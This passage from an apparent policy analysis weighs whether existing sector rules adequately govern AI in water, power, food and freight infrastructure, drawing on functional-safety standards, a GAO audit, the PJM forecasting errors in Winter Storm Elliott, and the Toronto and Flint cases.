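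Researchers could test crowding out better by studying institutions. They could randomly assign city council members to a briefing on either catastrophic AI risk or an unrelated subject, then ask them all to divide ten hours of hearings among several topics, including the software at the local waterworks. If the members briefed on AI risk gave the waterworks less time than the others did, that would support the critics, even if those members said they were just as worried about their water as before.

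## The view that existing sector rules already cover infrastructure AI

Some people think infrastructure AI already gets plenty of scrutiny through existing sector rules. Federal limits on what may leave an American water treatment plant, for example, apply whether a person or a model sets the dose. A drinking-water regulator may therefore discover that a town's dosing model has drifted without asking about AI, while supervising frontier developers can't reveal this. On this view, a new AI regulator would mostly repeat the work of water, power and food inspectors, and would know less about the equipment.

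For example, at plants that treat river or lake water, the disinfectant level in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Plants serving more than 3,300 people must measure it continuously and report each day's lowest reading to the state. If a dosing model held the level at 0.1 for six hours, the plant would break the law and have to report it, even if nobody worked out what the model had done wrong.

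This limit dates from 1989, and it applies to a neural network without amendment. A rule about neural networks would have to define them, and vendors could spend years arguing over whether their products met the definition. Some rules also cover how a plant makes changes. For example, some sites that store large amounts of chlorine gas must review the safety effects of new technology before they install it. Connecting a learned model to the chlorine feed would probably require such a review, though a manager might regard it as an ordinary software upgrade.

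### An optimiser inside fixed limits

Engineers also have a way to use a component they don't fully trust. Suppose a plant normally needs between 1.5 and 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and a learned model sets a new target every five minutes to save chemicals. An ordinary controller rejects any target outside that range and returns to a fixed formula if the model stops responding. A second chlorine sensor, with its own wiring, feeds a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump at 5 milligrams per litre. The relay has no connection to the model, so the model can't switch it off, and the engineers who certify the relay don't need to know how the model works.

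The relay is a safety function, and functional safety is largely about showing how reliable such functions are. The main general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades them by safety integrity level:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
| --- | --- | --- |
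| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers choose a level according to how bad the accident would be and how often the function will have to act. For a function that rarely has to act, the calculation is roughly:

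accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the shutdown fails

Suppose that without the relay, the model and its controller would cause a serious overdose once in ten years, and that the relay fails one time in 100. The expected rate is then one accident in 1,000 years. If the model drifts and causes a dangerous situation every year, the expected rate rises to one accident in 100 years. So the engineers can certify the relay without understanding the model, but their estimate of the plant's safety still depends on how the model behaves. Operators could easily check this by counting how often the relay acts.

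Using a learned model as the safety function itself is much harder to justify. For ordinary safety software, engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code and review it. A learned model has no line of code for a rule such as "raise the dose after heavy rain", so a reviewer has nothing to check against the requirement. Engineers who relied on testing alone would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the minimum for level 3. They would normally have to repeat the trials after retraining the model.

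The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. Designers therefore usually keep the model outside the safety function. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report that covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

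The arrangement works best where stopping is safe. In the example, cutting power to the pump prevents an overdose but would make an underdose worse. To keep underdosed water from reaching people, the plant would have to stop supplying water, and the town would rely on its storage tanks. If the tanks ran low, pressure would fall, hydrants could fail and dirty groundwater could leak into the pipes. Shutting off equipment can also cause harm on the power grid. In the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected overloaded lines to protect them, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines and helped the failure spread.

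Fixed limits also can't prevent a bad choice within the permitted range. A dose of 1.5 that is ample on a clear day may be too low after a storm. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that models trained on past data perform poorly in cascading failures and other unprecedented events. They accept full automation, with safeguards, for jobs such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow. For restoring service after a failure, they want a person to approve each action first, which seems a reasonable division.

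CISA's guidance suggests that safety thresholds may move from fixed values to "anomaly detection of increasingly sophisticated faults" as plants gain experience. Such a system could detect that 1.5 is too low after a storm. But if it is also a learned model, it is as hard to certify as the optimiser, so the plant loses the main advantage of a simple relay.

### What inspectors check in each sector

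American rules differ greatly across the four sectors below, and the table gives only a few examples from each. The last two columns are judgements about which slow errors the rules would catch.

| Sector | Main checks | Slow AI error that inspectors would probably catch | Slow AI error they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking water | Disinfectant and germ tests, chemical by-products, site surveys | Chlorine drifting below the legal minimum | A shrinking safety margin on wet days |
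| Electricity | Grid frequency, relay maintenance, operator training | Forecasts bad enough to disturb the frequency repeatedly | Forecasts that make the operator buy too much reserve power |
| Food | Hazard plans, temperature records, inspection of carcasses | A cooker running below its required temperature | A camera that passes slightly more spoiled items each month |
| Freight | Track, brakes, drivers' hours, automatic train stops | Schedules that push truck drivers past their legal hours | Software that flags fewer overheating wheel bearings |

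Milk has one of the strictest checks. A typical American pasteuriser heats milk to at least 72°C for 15 seconds, and a valve sends any cooler milk back to be reheated. Inspectors test the controls every three months and seal them so staff can't change the settings. If a dairy let a learned model manage its heating to save energy, the valve would still protect customers just as well.

Existing rules for rail freight would check some uses of AI better than others. On many American main lines, positive train control automatically brakes a train if the crew is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. It would also stop a train that had followed a bad plan from routing software. But when a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, no federal rule set the wheel-bearing temperature at which a railroad had to stop a train. The second of three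 trackside detectors the train passed measured a bearing at 103°F above the air temperature, well below the railroad's own threshold for stopping. The third measured 253°F above, too late to prevent the derailment. AI had no known part in this, but the same gap would leave railroads to decide how cautious a model that predicts bearing failures should be.

Even a good limit can take a long time to reveal gradual drift. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in water to form chemicals called trihalomethanes, and studies have linked long exposure to them with bladder cancer. The American limit is 80 micrograms per litre, averaged over four quarterly tests at each sampling site. Suppose a site normally measures 60, and a change in the dosing model raises this to 100:

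| Quarter after the change | Test result | Average of the last four tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100 | 70 |
| Second | 100 | 80 |
| Third | 100 | 90 |

The site doesn't exceed the limit until the third test, up to nine months after the change. An early-warning formula that gives the latest test extra weight would require the utility to review its operations after the second test. A delay of up to nine months is probably acceptable for a cancer risk that builds up over decades, but it would be far too long for a parasite.

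Existing rules can also miss rare failures, because a limit covers only what someone thought to measure, and only as strictly as they set it. During the Milwaukee outbreak of 1993, the treated water met the state and federal standards then in force, and the federal government tightened its filtration rules afterwards. A model could similarly fail during an unusual storm while meeting every limit. Years of good compliance records would be weak evidence against that risk, because most of the recorded days had ordinary weather.

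Some sectors also have too few inspectors to find many problems between accidents. Federal law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect high-risk domestic food plants only once every three years and others once every five. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the main safety regulator for warehouses, and its state partners have fewer than 2,000 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces. Food plants must keep and review their own temperature records between visits, so the rules don't depend entirely on inspectors. But this self-monitoring works better for cookers than for cameras, because a camera's mistakes may leave no record.

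The agencies also say they are short of staff for newer duties. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture had not fully met five of 16 legal requirements for supporting the food sector's cybersecurity. Both blamed a lack of staff and resources. Since they struggle to share warnings about hackers, they probably don't have staff to spare for auditing camera software.

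### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known general case for placing most defences against AI risks downstream, in the organisations and sectors that use AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread and stayed under human control. They also argue that a model's developer often can't tell whether someone requesting a persuasive email is a marketer or a fraudster, while the recipient's email system can check the sender and the links.

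The argument suits a waterworks well, because its staff know the plant and no frontier developer does. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the need for safety slows adoption, which gives regulators time. They had reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting which defendants might commit another crime. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used the kind of model behind chatbots.

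It is unclear how far that finding applies to machinery, because some industrial controllers now come with learned models built in, so a plant might adopt AI without deciding to. However, federal agencies that surveyed their sectors in early 2024 reported that operators mainly used AI for functions that were already partly automated, which is consistent with gradual adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly "predicted" sepsis that doctors had already noticed. A dosing model could have the same flaw if it were trained on records in which operators had already corrected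 the dose.

The example supports their warning about complex models, but it also weakens the case for relying on existing rules. Hospitals are among the most regulated workplaces, yet many used the tool. University researchers were able to measure the failure, which they then published, because the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis. A water utility rarely learns which customers its water made ill.

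In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that institutions need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, including but not limited to alignment (making a model pursue what people intend). They call resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover, "the most neglected component today". So it would be a mistake to cite Kapoor and Narayanan as saying that present rules are good enough or that infrastructure AI needs no further attention.

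Both CISA's guidance and the fixed-limits design rely on staff being able to run a waterworks by hand, at least for a while, when the software fails. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure comes originally from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report in which the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, asks for more spending on security. Some of the other 85% could presumably manage part of the work, and a failed optimiser wouldn't necessarily disable the ordinary controls. Even so, many operators have a weaker fallback than the safety argument requires.

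This view may get weaker still if AI gradually replaces workers, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect in *Load-Bearing*, because fewer people would be able to step in. A chlorine limit would still apply at a plant with half the staff, but a breach would only alert the remaining operators to a problem, and they would have less time to fix it.

### The audit of federal risk assessments

If the agencies closest to the equipment understand it best, they should be able to say where AI is most dangerous. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the nine agencies that lead on critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. They produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked each assessment for six basic steps:

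| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The level of risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. An agency needs to know it to judge whether a dosing model deserves more attention than a chatbot that answers billing questions. Only one of the 17 assessments estimated any likelihoods. GAO didn't say which sector that assessment covered, so readers can't tell whether the assessment for water was better or worse than the one for power.

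The agencies had reasonable excuses. They had little time, and the template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) didn't ask for likelihoods. They also said they lacked data on how their sectors used AI and what had gone wrong. The data problem they described matters most, because more time or a better template wouldn't have fixed it.

DHS agreed to improve its guidance by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked the original order in January 2025, and in March he began a wider review of infrastructure policy. DHS says no sector can prepare a new assessment until the review ends. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned.

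This counts against the claim that sector agencies already have AI under control. Together they listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, but almost none could say how likely any harm was. None of this shows that any plant is unsafe, since a state water official may know every chlorine reading in a town without having heard of the federal assessments.

### New advice in 2026

The federal government has since added mostly advice on infrastructure AI. The most practical is CISA's December 2025 guidance, which advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to keep an inventory of every AI component. It also recommends logging each model's inputs and outputs, and labeling the model's actions to distinguish them from those of staff. Under the guidance, contracts should require vendors to disclose any AI in their products, warn customers if it can give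 improper advice, and let the operator turn it off.

In April 2026 NIST began writing a profile for infrastructure, a version of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, say the profile will address the need for systems that behave predictably and fail safely. They asked operators to send examples of current uses and gaps in existing advice, which suggests that NIST, like the sector agencies, lacked some of this information.

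Other documents are mainly about security. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft published in September, gives more attention to water, food and freight rail than earlier editions did. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency released ten practices for handling AI incidents, and Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* matches those practices to the company's own products. On 1 December the Department of Energy published advice on using cloud computing safely. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) points out that the advice is entirely voluntary and mentions the grid's binding cybersecurity rules only once.

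Unlike the chlorine limit or the seals on a pasteuriser, these documents are voluntary. They may still change what utilities do, since a buyer can copy CISA's terms into a contract and an insurer can ask whether a plant follows them. The national boiler code was also voluntary until states wrote it into law.

Advice is most useful to organisations that have staff to read it. CSET found at its 2024 workshop that differences in money and staff strongly affected how well operators could manage AI risk. Even in companies with plenty of managers, it was often unclear who was responsible for AI risk, and one participant described it as a "hot potato" that executives passed around. CISA could help smaller operators directly, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, reports that the agency is rebuilding after staff cuts.

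Making CISA's advice on record-keeping binding would be a modest way to strengthen the existing system. A water regulator who sees a low chlorine reading could then ask for a record of what the model had recommended at the time, and find out whether the model, the sensor or the operator was at fault. State inspectors already visit these plants and read their logs, so the extra work would be small. But after the 2023 lawsuit over cybersecurity checks, the Environmental Protection Agency would probably need a formal new regulation, or a law from Congress, to require this nationwide.

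## The view that infrastructure AI is under-governed

A waterworks manager can follow every existing rule and still install a dosing model that nobody outside the company has tested. Some researchers and engineers think this is dangerous because utilities may soon come to depend on the technology before they discover its weaknesses. Their argument doesn't require evidence that AI in plants has already killed many people.

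### Adoption ahead of safeguards

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the fullest recent case for this view in December 2026. In it, Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to contain the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The researchers think the stakes are higher this time. If a bank's model fails, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but if a utility's AI-enabled control system fails, people could lose power or water.

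Proponents of this view also warn that fixing problems later could become prohibitively expensive. Suppose a waterworks installs a dosing model this year. At first the old formula still works and someone on every shift remembers how to use it, so switching back takes an afternoon. Over the next five years those operators retire, the supplier stops supporting the old controller, and the plant gets used to a smaller chlorine bill. Switching back now means hiring and training people and buying equipment, although nobody decided to make the change permanent.

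AI also depends on the infrastructure that uses it, because it runs in data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. If a water company's pump-scheduling model runs in a distant data centre, a blackout there could disable the model even if the company still has electricity. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, one of the three Carnegie researchers, calls for stress tests of the systems that AI runs on, to check that the failure of one component doesn't spread to the rest. Kolasky is also a senior vice-president at Exiger, which sells software for managing supply-chain risk.

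The comparison with the internet is fair in one important respect, which is that each connection made sense to the utility that installed it. An engineer could check a remote pump without driving to it, and the cost of securing thousands of such connections came years later. But the internet became dangerous to utilities because attackers looked for exposed equipment, whereas a badly fitted forecast involves no attacker. A utility can also switch off an optimiser more easily than it can disconnect from the internet, at least while the old controls remain in place. The internet is also only one precedent, and it was chosen because it went badly.

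Some practitioners share the concern. Robert Lee reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into direct control of equipment, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for operational technology and so gains if utilities take the warning seriously. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee suggests that boards would push these products less hard if they weren't called "AI", and that this pressure shortens testing.

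Lee accepts that earlier uses of machine learning, such as weather forecasting, weren't especially worrying, because people still made the critical decisions, but is concerned about future uses. If the AI market crashes, a supplier could go bankrupt and its product could stop working overnight. A plant that keeps poor records may never find out why something failed.

Lee's evidence is weaker than the argument. Companies with thorough monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry, but those companies probably also have more staff and better backups. Ransomware is also a different problem from a faulty model. After four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the OT Cyber Coalition likewise concluded that the ability to keep operating should be central to AI security policy, but it too focused mainly on attacks.

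### How small failures could accumulate

If one in 250 of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems had an AI failure each year that killed one person, 200 people would die every year, and probably none of the deaths would make national news. Nobody has counted separate failures like these, though adding them up requires no theory of collapse.

A more ambitious argument is that small failures make a society less able to survive later ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken institutions over time, until an event that a healthy society could have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

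Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, spread surveillance, put many people out of work and made financial markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries busy with their own emergencies fail to help one another. Seemingly minor errors in AI systems get worse under these conditions and disrupt hospitals and communications.

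One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it. Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor for warning signs, and proposes computer simulations to refine the idea.

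The argument needs some adjustment to apply to infrastructure. The power grids in the scenario fail because someone attacks them, and most of the earlier damage is social, so a faulty dosing model plays almost no part. The scenario also shows how a collapse could happen, but not that it is likely. Still, engineers will recognise the pattern of a system that loses its spare capacity unnoticed and then fails under a load it used to withstand. That can happen to one town's water supply without threatening humanity.

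Kasirzadeh would keep central oversight of the most advanced AI and add a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. For example, if a water regulator found that few water plants could still operate by hand, it would tell the electricity regulator, because a blackout is one event that would force plants to operate that way.

### Faults that utilities share

Small failures are also more dangerous when they happen at the same time. Imagine 100 utilities, each with a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. The expected number of failures is one a year, whether the utilities use 100 unrelated models or the same one. The chance of a very bad year differs enormously:

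| Failures in one year | Unrelated models | One fault shared by all | A tenth of the risk shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 99% | 40% |
| One to nine | 63% | Impossible | 59% |
| Ten or more | 8 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the 100 utilities used unrelated models, ten or more would fail together about once in 13 million years. If their models shared one fault, all 100 would fail at once in one year out of 100, on average, and none would fail in the other 99. A regulator who looked only at a typical decade would probably think the shared model was safer.

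The right-hand column is the most realistic. There, each utility has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that disables them all. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the share of the risk that comes from a common cause. Even with a beta of a tenth, a year with ten or more failures is about 13,000 times as likely as with unrelated models. So making each utility's model somewhat more reliable does little to prevent such a year unless it also removes the shared fault.

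Simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over a century, because neighbours with failures of their own can't help. During a winter storm in December 2022, the eastern grid operator PJM sent emergency power to the Tennessee Valley Authority early on the first morning. By the next morning PJM was short of power itself and could send nothing while the Authority and another neighbour, Duke, were cutting off some of their customers.

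The best-known recent example of a common-cause failure is the CrowdStrike outage. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st input when it had received only 20. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, so some organisations took days to recover.

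The CrowdStrike outage showed that one supplier can disable thousands of organisations within minutes. It is weak evidence about bad decisions by AI, because the fault was an ordinary programming error, even though the company also uses machine learning to detect attacks. Power and water supplies largely kept running, probably in part because many plants keep their control systems separate from their office computers. The crash was also obvious immediately, whereas if an update made a shared dosing model add slightly too little chlorine, the plants would keep running and the supplier might not learn of the mistake for months.

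A supplier can limit this danger by sending each update to a few customers first and waiting. That works for a fault that shows up immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not for one that appears only in a storm. It also doesn't help if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the AI crash Lee warns about could be another common cause of failure.

### Operators out of practice

Plants usually plan for operators to take over when a model fails, but operators need practice to do that well. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases while removing the routine work that kept their skills fresh. A water operator who used to adjust the dose several times a week may go three years without doing so, then have to take over during the worst storm of the decade, when the right dose is hardest to judge.

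Nobody has published a good measurement of skill loss among operators of AI-controlled plants, but there is some evidence from medicine. A 2025 study in Poland followed 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. They found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, but it still suggests that experienced people can lose skill within months.

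Early evidence from office work supports the same conclusion. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 literature review for the British engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, cites Anthropic research which found that relying on AI assistants may weaken professional skills. However, writing software is very different from running a pump, and an operator has alarms and gauges that a programmer doesn't.

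The problem can start before a plant automates anything, if staff get used to agreeing with a tool that only gives advice. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion article by the analyst Anna Corsaro, describes this process without giving any cases. The process is plausible, because an operator who has accepted 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the 501st independently.

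A plant can slow the loss of manual skill by having staff run it by hand on a quiet day each month. This uses more chemicals and staff time, and it prepares staff poorly for a storm, so a simulator would be better where the utility can afford one. Staff who join after the model is installed are harder to help because they have no earlier manual skill to maintain.

### A model that no longer fits its plant

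A model learns from a plant's past data, so it gradually fits less well as the plant changes. This is called drift. It can happen when the utility replaces a pump, a sensor ages or a new housing estate alters demand, even if the model itself stays the same.

Suppose a model estimates how much chlorine the impurities in a river will use up, then adds enough to leave 1 milligram per litre in the treated water. Farming upstream changes, and the amount the river uses up beyond the model's estimate grows by 0.1 milligrams per litre each year. After five years, only 0.5 milligrams per litre remain on a normal day, but the plant has passed every test because the legal minimum is 0.2. Then a storm washes in mud that uses up another 0.4, which leaves 0.1 and puts the plant below the minimum overnight. The same storm in the first year would have left 0.6.

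A well-designed plant would avoid this by measuring the leftover chlorine and correcting the dose. Drift is more dangerous where operators check the results late, rarely or never, as with a camera that rejects spoiled food.

Electricity forecasting shows how an operator can keep drift under control. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It forecasts demand with neural networks and programs that look for similar days in the past, according to a training presentation (PJM, 2023). Rooftop solar panels have steadily reduced the power that homes draw from the grid at midday, so a model trained on old data would overestimate demand. PJM routinely retrains its neural networks, measures its errors every day and publishes an explanation of them every month. It can do this because actual demand is known within the hour.

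### Documented failures

There are few public, verified failures of AI in water, power, food and freight. That is weak evidence of how many have happened, because most plant failures would never reach an incident database. The best-documented case involves the same PJM forecasts.

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought record drops in temperature to much of North America just before Christmas. PJM forecast a peak demand of 127,000 megawatts for 23 December, but the actual peak was 136,010, about 7% higher. PJM told S&P Global (2023) that "the model had never seen the conditions". According to PJM's review of the storm, included in Kentucky Power's *KPCO Response to Show Cause Order*, PJM had trained its models on three years of data. No day in those years combined such a sharp drop in temperature with a holiday and a weekend.

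Staff who distrusted the original forecast of 124,600 megawatts added 2,400, which corrected about a fifth of the error. When demand on the morning of the 23rd was lower than they expected, they attributed this to the holiday and wrongly assumed that the effect would last into the next day. They had already made a preliminary forecast of 124,000 megawatts for the 24th, when the evening peak was about 136,000.

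PJM never had to cut off its customers. It had about 158,000 megawatts of capacity ready for the 23rd, according to the review in Kentucky Power's filing, so even a 9,000-megawatt forecasting error should have left plenty to spare. The margin shrank mainly because power stations broke down or couldn't get gas. By the next morning about 47,000 megawatts were unavailable, five times the size of the forecasting error. The storm therefore shows that a learned model can fail in rare conditions, and at the same time as other parts of the system, but not that AI nearly caused a blackout.

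It does support Sharma and Pursiainen's warning about unprecedented events. The same storm also reveals a common cause of error other than a shared supplier. The grid operator for the central plains misjudged its peak demand by 9%, and the one for much of the Midwest by 5.5%, although operators normally aim for an error of no more than 3%. They used various forecasting tools, all of which relied on past weather. New England's forecast of peak demand was accurate, partly because fewer homes there heat with electricity.

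Texas had a different problem, which came from a software upgrade just before the season when the forecast mattered most. On 6 December the state's grid operator, ERCOT, installed a new version of forecasting software from the company Itron that counted the effect of holidays twice. Staff noticed before the storm and switched to a backup. The backup relied on a single weather provider and made larger errors than Itron's models would have made, according to an ERCOT forecaster. Actual demand on 22 December was nearly 9% above the forecast. Itron says its software wasn't at fault and that ERCOT hadn't had time to test the changes.

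According to S&P Global, Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak demand of North America's nine grid operators. Nothing in the storm suggests that a fault in the software spread from one operator to another. But if an undetected error did affect them all, neighbouring grids could run short of power in the same hour and be unable to help one another.

The case also shows a gap in governance. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the federal energy regulator, told S&P Global that there were no industry standards for demand forecasts, and that operators judge them by their average error when "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Recent results support her second point. RTO Insider's *load forecast error*, a collection of news summaries, reports an error of only 1.17% for PJM's forecasts of hourly peaks in November 2025. During a January storm two months later,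 PJM's errors were relatively high again. This time it expected too much demand, which is usually the safer mistake.

In June 2022, Toronto's health department began using a machine-learning model from the company Cann Forecast to decide when two often-polluted beaches were safe for swimming. The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) reports that the experiment began to go wrong almost immediately. The department used the model's prediction instead of the daily bacteria test result, even when the test had found high levels of *E. coli*. City officials told the Toronto Star that the tests were a day old and conditions might have improved since.

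The beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe. The developer had claimed over 90% accuracy, but that figure can be misleading when unsafe days are rare. If water is safe on 90 days out of 100, a model that always predicts safe water is 90% accurate and misses every unsafe day. Anyone buying a model to detect rare events should ask how many of those events it catches. Silverstein makes the same point about forecasts.

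The failure came to light because the city kept testing the water. A campaigner compared the predictions with the tests in a spreadsheet and found that the model was right less than half the time. The City of Toronto's *about beach water quality* now describes daily samples, not predictions, as the basis for the city's warnings. A utility that stopped taking its own measurements after buying a model could not have made this comparison.

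Clear cases in food and freight are harder to find. In July 2021, three robots collided in an Ocado grocery warehouse in south-east London and started a fire. Software directs the robots, but public accounts don't establish that a learned model caused the collision. Other well-known failures in this area had nothing to do with AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how KFC's switch to a single new depot and an untried IT system left many of its British restaurants without chicken in 2018. A grocer that let one model plan all its deliveries could make the same mistake, but no failure on that scale seems to have been traced to AI so far.

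### What infrastructure AI does well

Any rule that delays AI also delays its benefits, and the city of Flint, Michigan, did measurable harm by abandoning a useful model. Lead from old pipes began contaminating Flint's drinking water in 2014, and the city had poor records of which homes had such pipes. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a model that estimated the chance of lead at each address from information such as the age and value of the house. In 2017, crews following its predictions dug at 8,833 homes and found pipes that needed replacing at 6,228 of them, or about 70%.

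In 2018 the city brought in a new contractor, which stopped using the model, and crews began digging up whole neighbourhoods. Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic that they had made 10,531 digs by mid-December and found only 1,567 pipes to replace, a hit rate of 15%. At the earlier hit rate, about 2,240 digs would have found as many. This comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because crews had already visited many of the homes most likely to have lead pipes. But they were also digging in areas where the model expected little lead. Families with lead pipes waited longer to have them replaced.

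Residents understandably wanted every home checked, since officials had already wrongly told them their water was safe. The case still shows that keeping AI out of infrastructure can hurt people. It also shows that a model is much easier to trust when people soon find out whether each prediction was right, as crews in Flint did whenever they dug a hole.

Companies report most of the other measured benefits themselves. Google reported in 2018 that an AI system controlling the cooling in its data centres was cutting the energy used for cooling by about 30%. The system proposed new settings every five minutes, a separate program checked them against fixed limits, and operators could take over at any time. This suggests that large savings are possible with conventional safeguards in place, though a data centre differs from a waterworks. For electricity, a forecasting error of 1.17% on a demand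 of 100,000 megawatts is 1,170 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A grid operator with forecasts that good can keep fewer power stations running in reserve on ordinary days.

Coldicutt and colleagues analysed 333 sources and conclude that AI measurably improves efficiency, safety monitoring and prediction across critical infrastructure, but also introduces new ways to fail that buyers often can't see. Their detailed cases are driverless vehicles and finance, so this isn't direct evidence about water or power. They also judge that AI in engineered systems faces much more scrutiny than consumer or office software, which counts against the claim that infrastructure AI is under-governed, at least compared with office AI assistants.

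### Manual fallback and local variety

Defenders of the present system can also argue that most AI failures will stay small, because engineers built water and power systems to keep working when a part fails, whether that part is a model or a machine. The 2022 storm is good evidence for this argument. PJM had held its yearly winter emergency drill on 3 November and a cold-weather exercise on 16 December, a week before its forecasts went wrong. When supplies ran short, its staff cut exports, ordered power stations to exceed their normal output and called on customers who had agreed to use less. Grid operators in Texas also had a second forecast ready when they stopped trusting the first.

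But a fallback's value depends on its condition. The Texan backup made larger errors than the software it replaced, and many operators doubt they could run their plants by hand for more than two days. PJM is also far better staffed than a small town's waterworks. The defence is strongest for large operators that rehearse, which may also be the operators that least need new rules.

Variety among utilities also helps contain failures. Utilities differ in their water sources, pumps and staff, so a model fitted to one plant can go wrong without affecting the next. Splitting utilities among several suppliers also limits the damage. Suppose the 100 utilities in the earlier example buy from ten suppliers, ten utilities to each, and each supplier has a 1% chance a year of a fault that disables all its customers. The average is still one failed utility a year. At least ten utilities now fail in the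 same year about once a decade, but 20 or more do so only about once in 230 years, and all 100 would almost never fail together.

Variety makes a national emergency much less likely, as long as the faults are independent. It gave less protection in December 2022, when grid operators with different software all faced the same unfamiliar weather. Variety can also shrink without any utility choosing to reduce it. Lee expects a market correction to bring consolidation among AI vendors. If ten suppliers became three of equal size, a fault in any one of them would disable about 33 of the 100 utilities.

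## What AI laws require of frontier developers and of infrastructure operators

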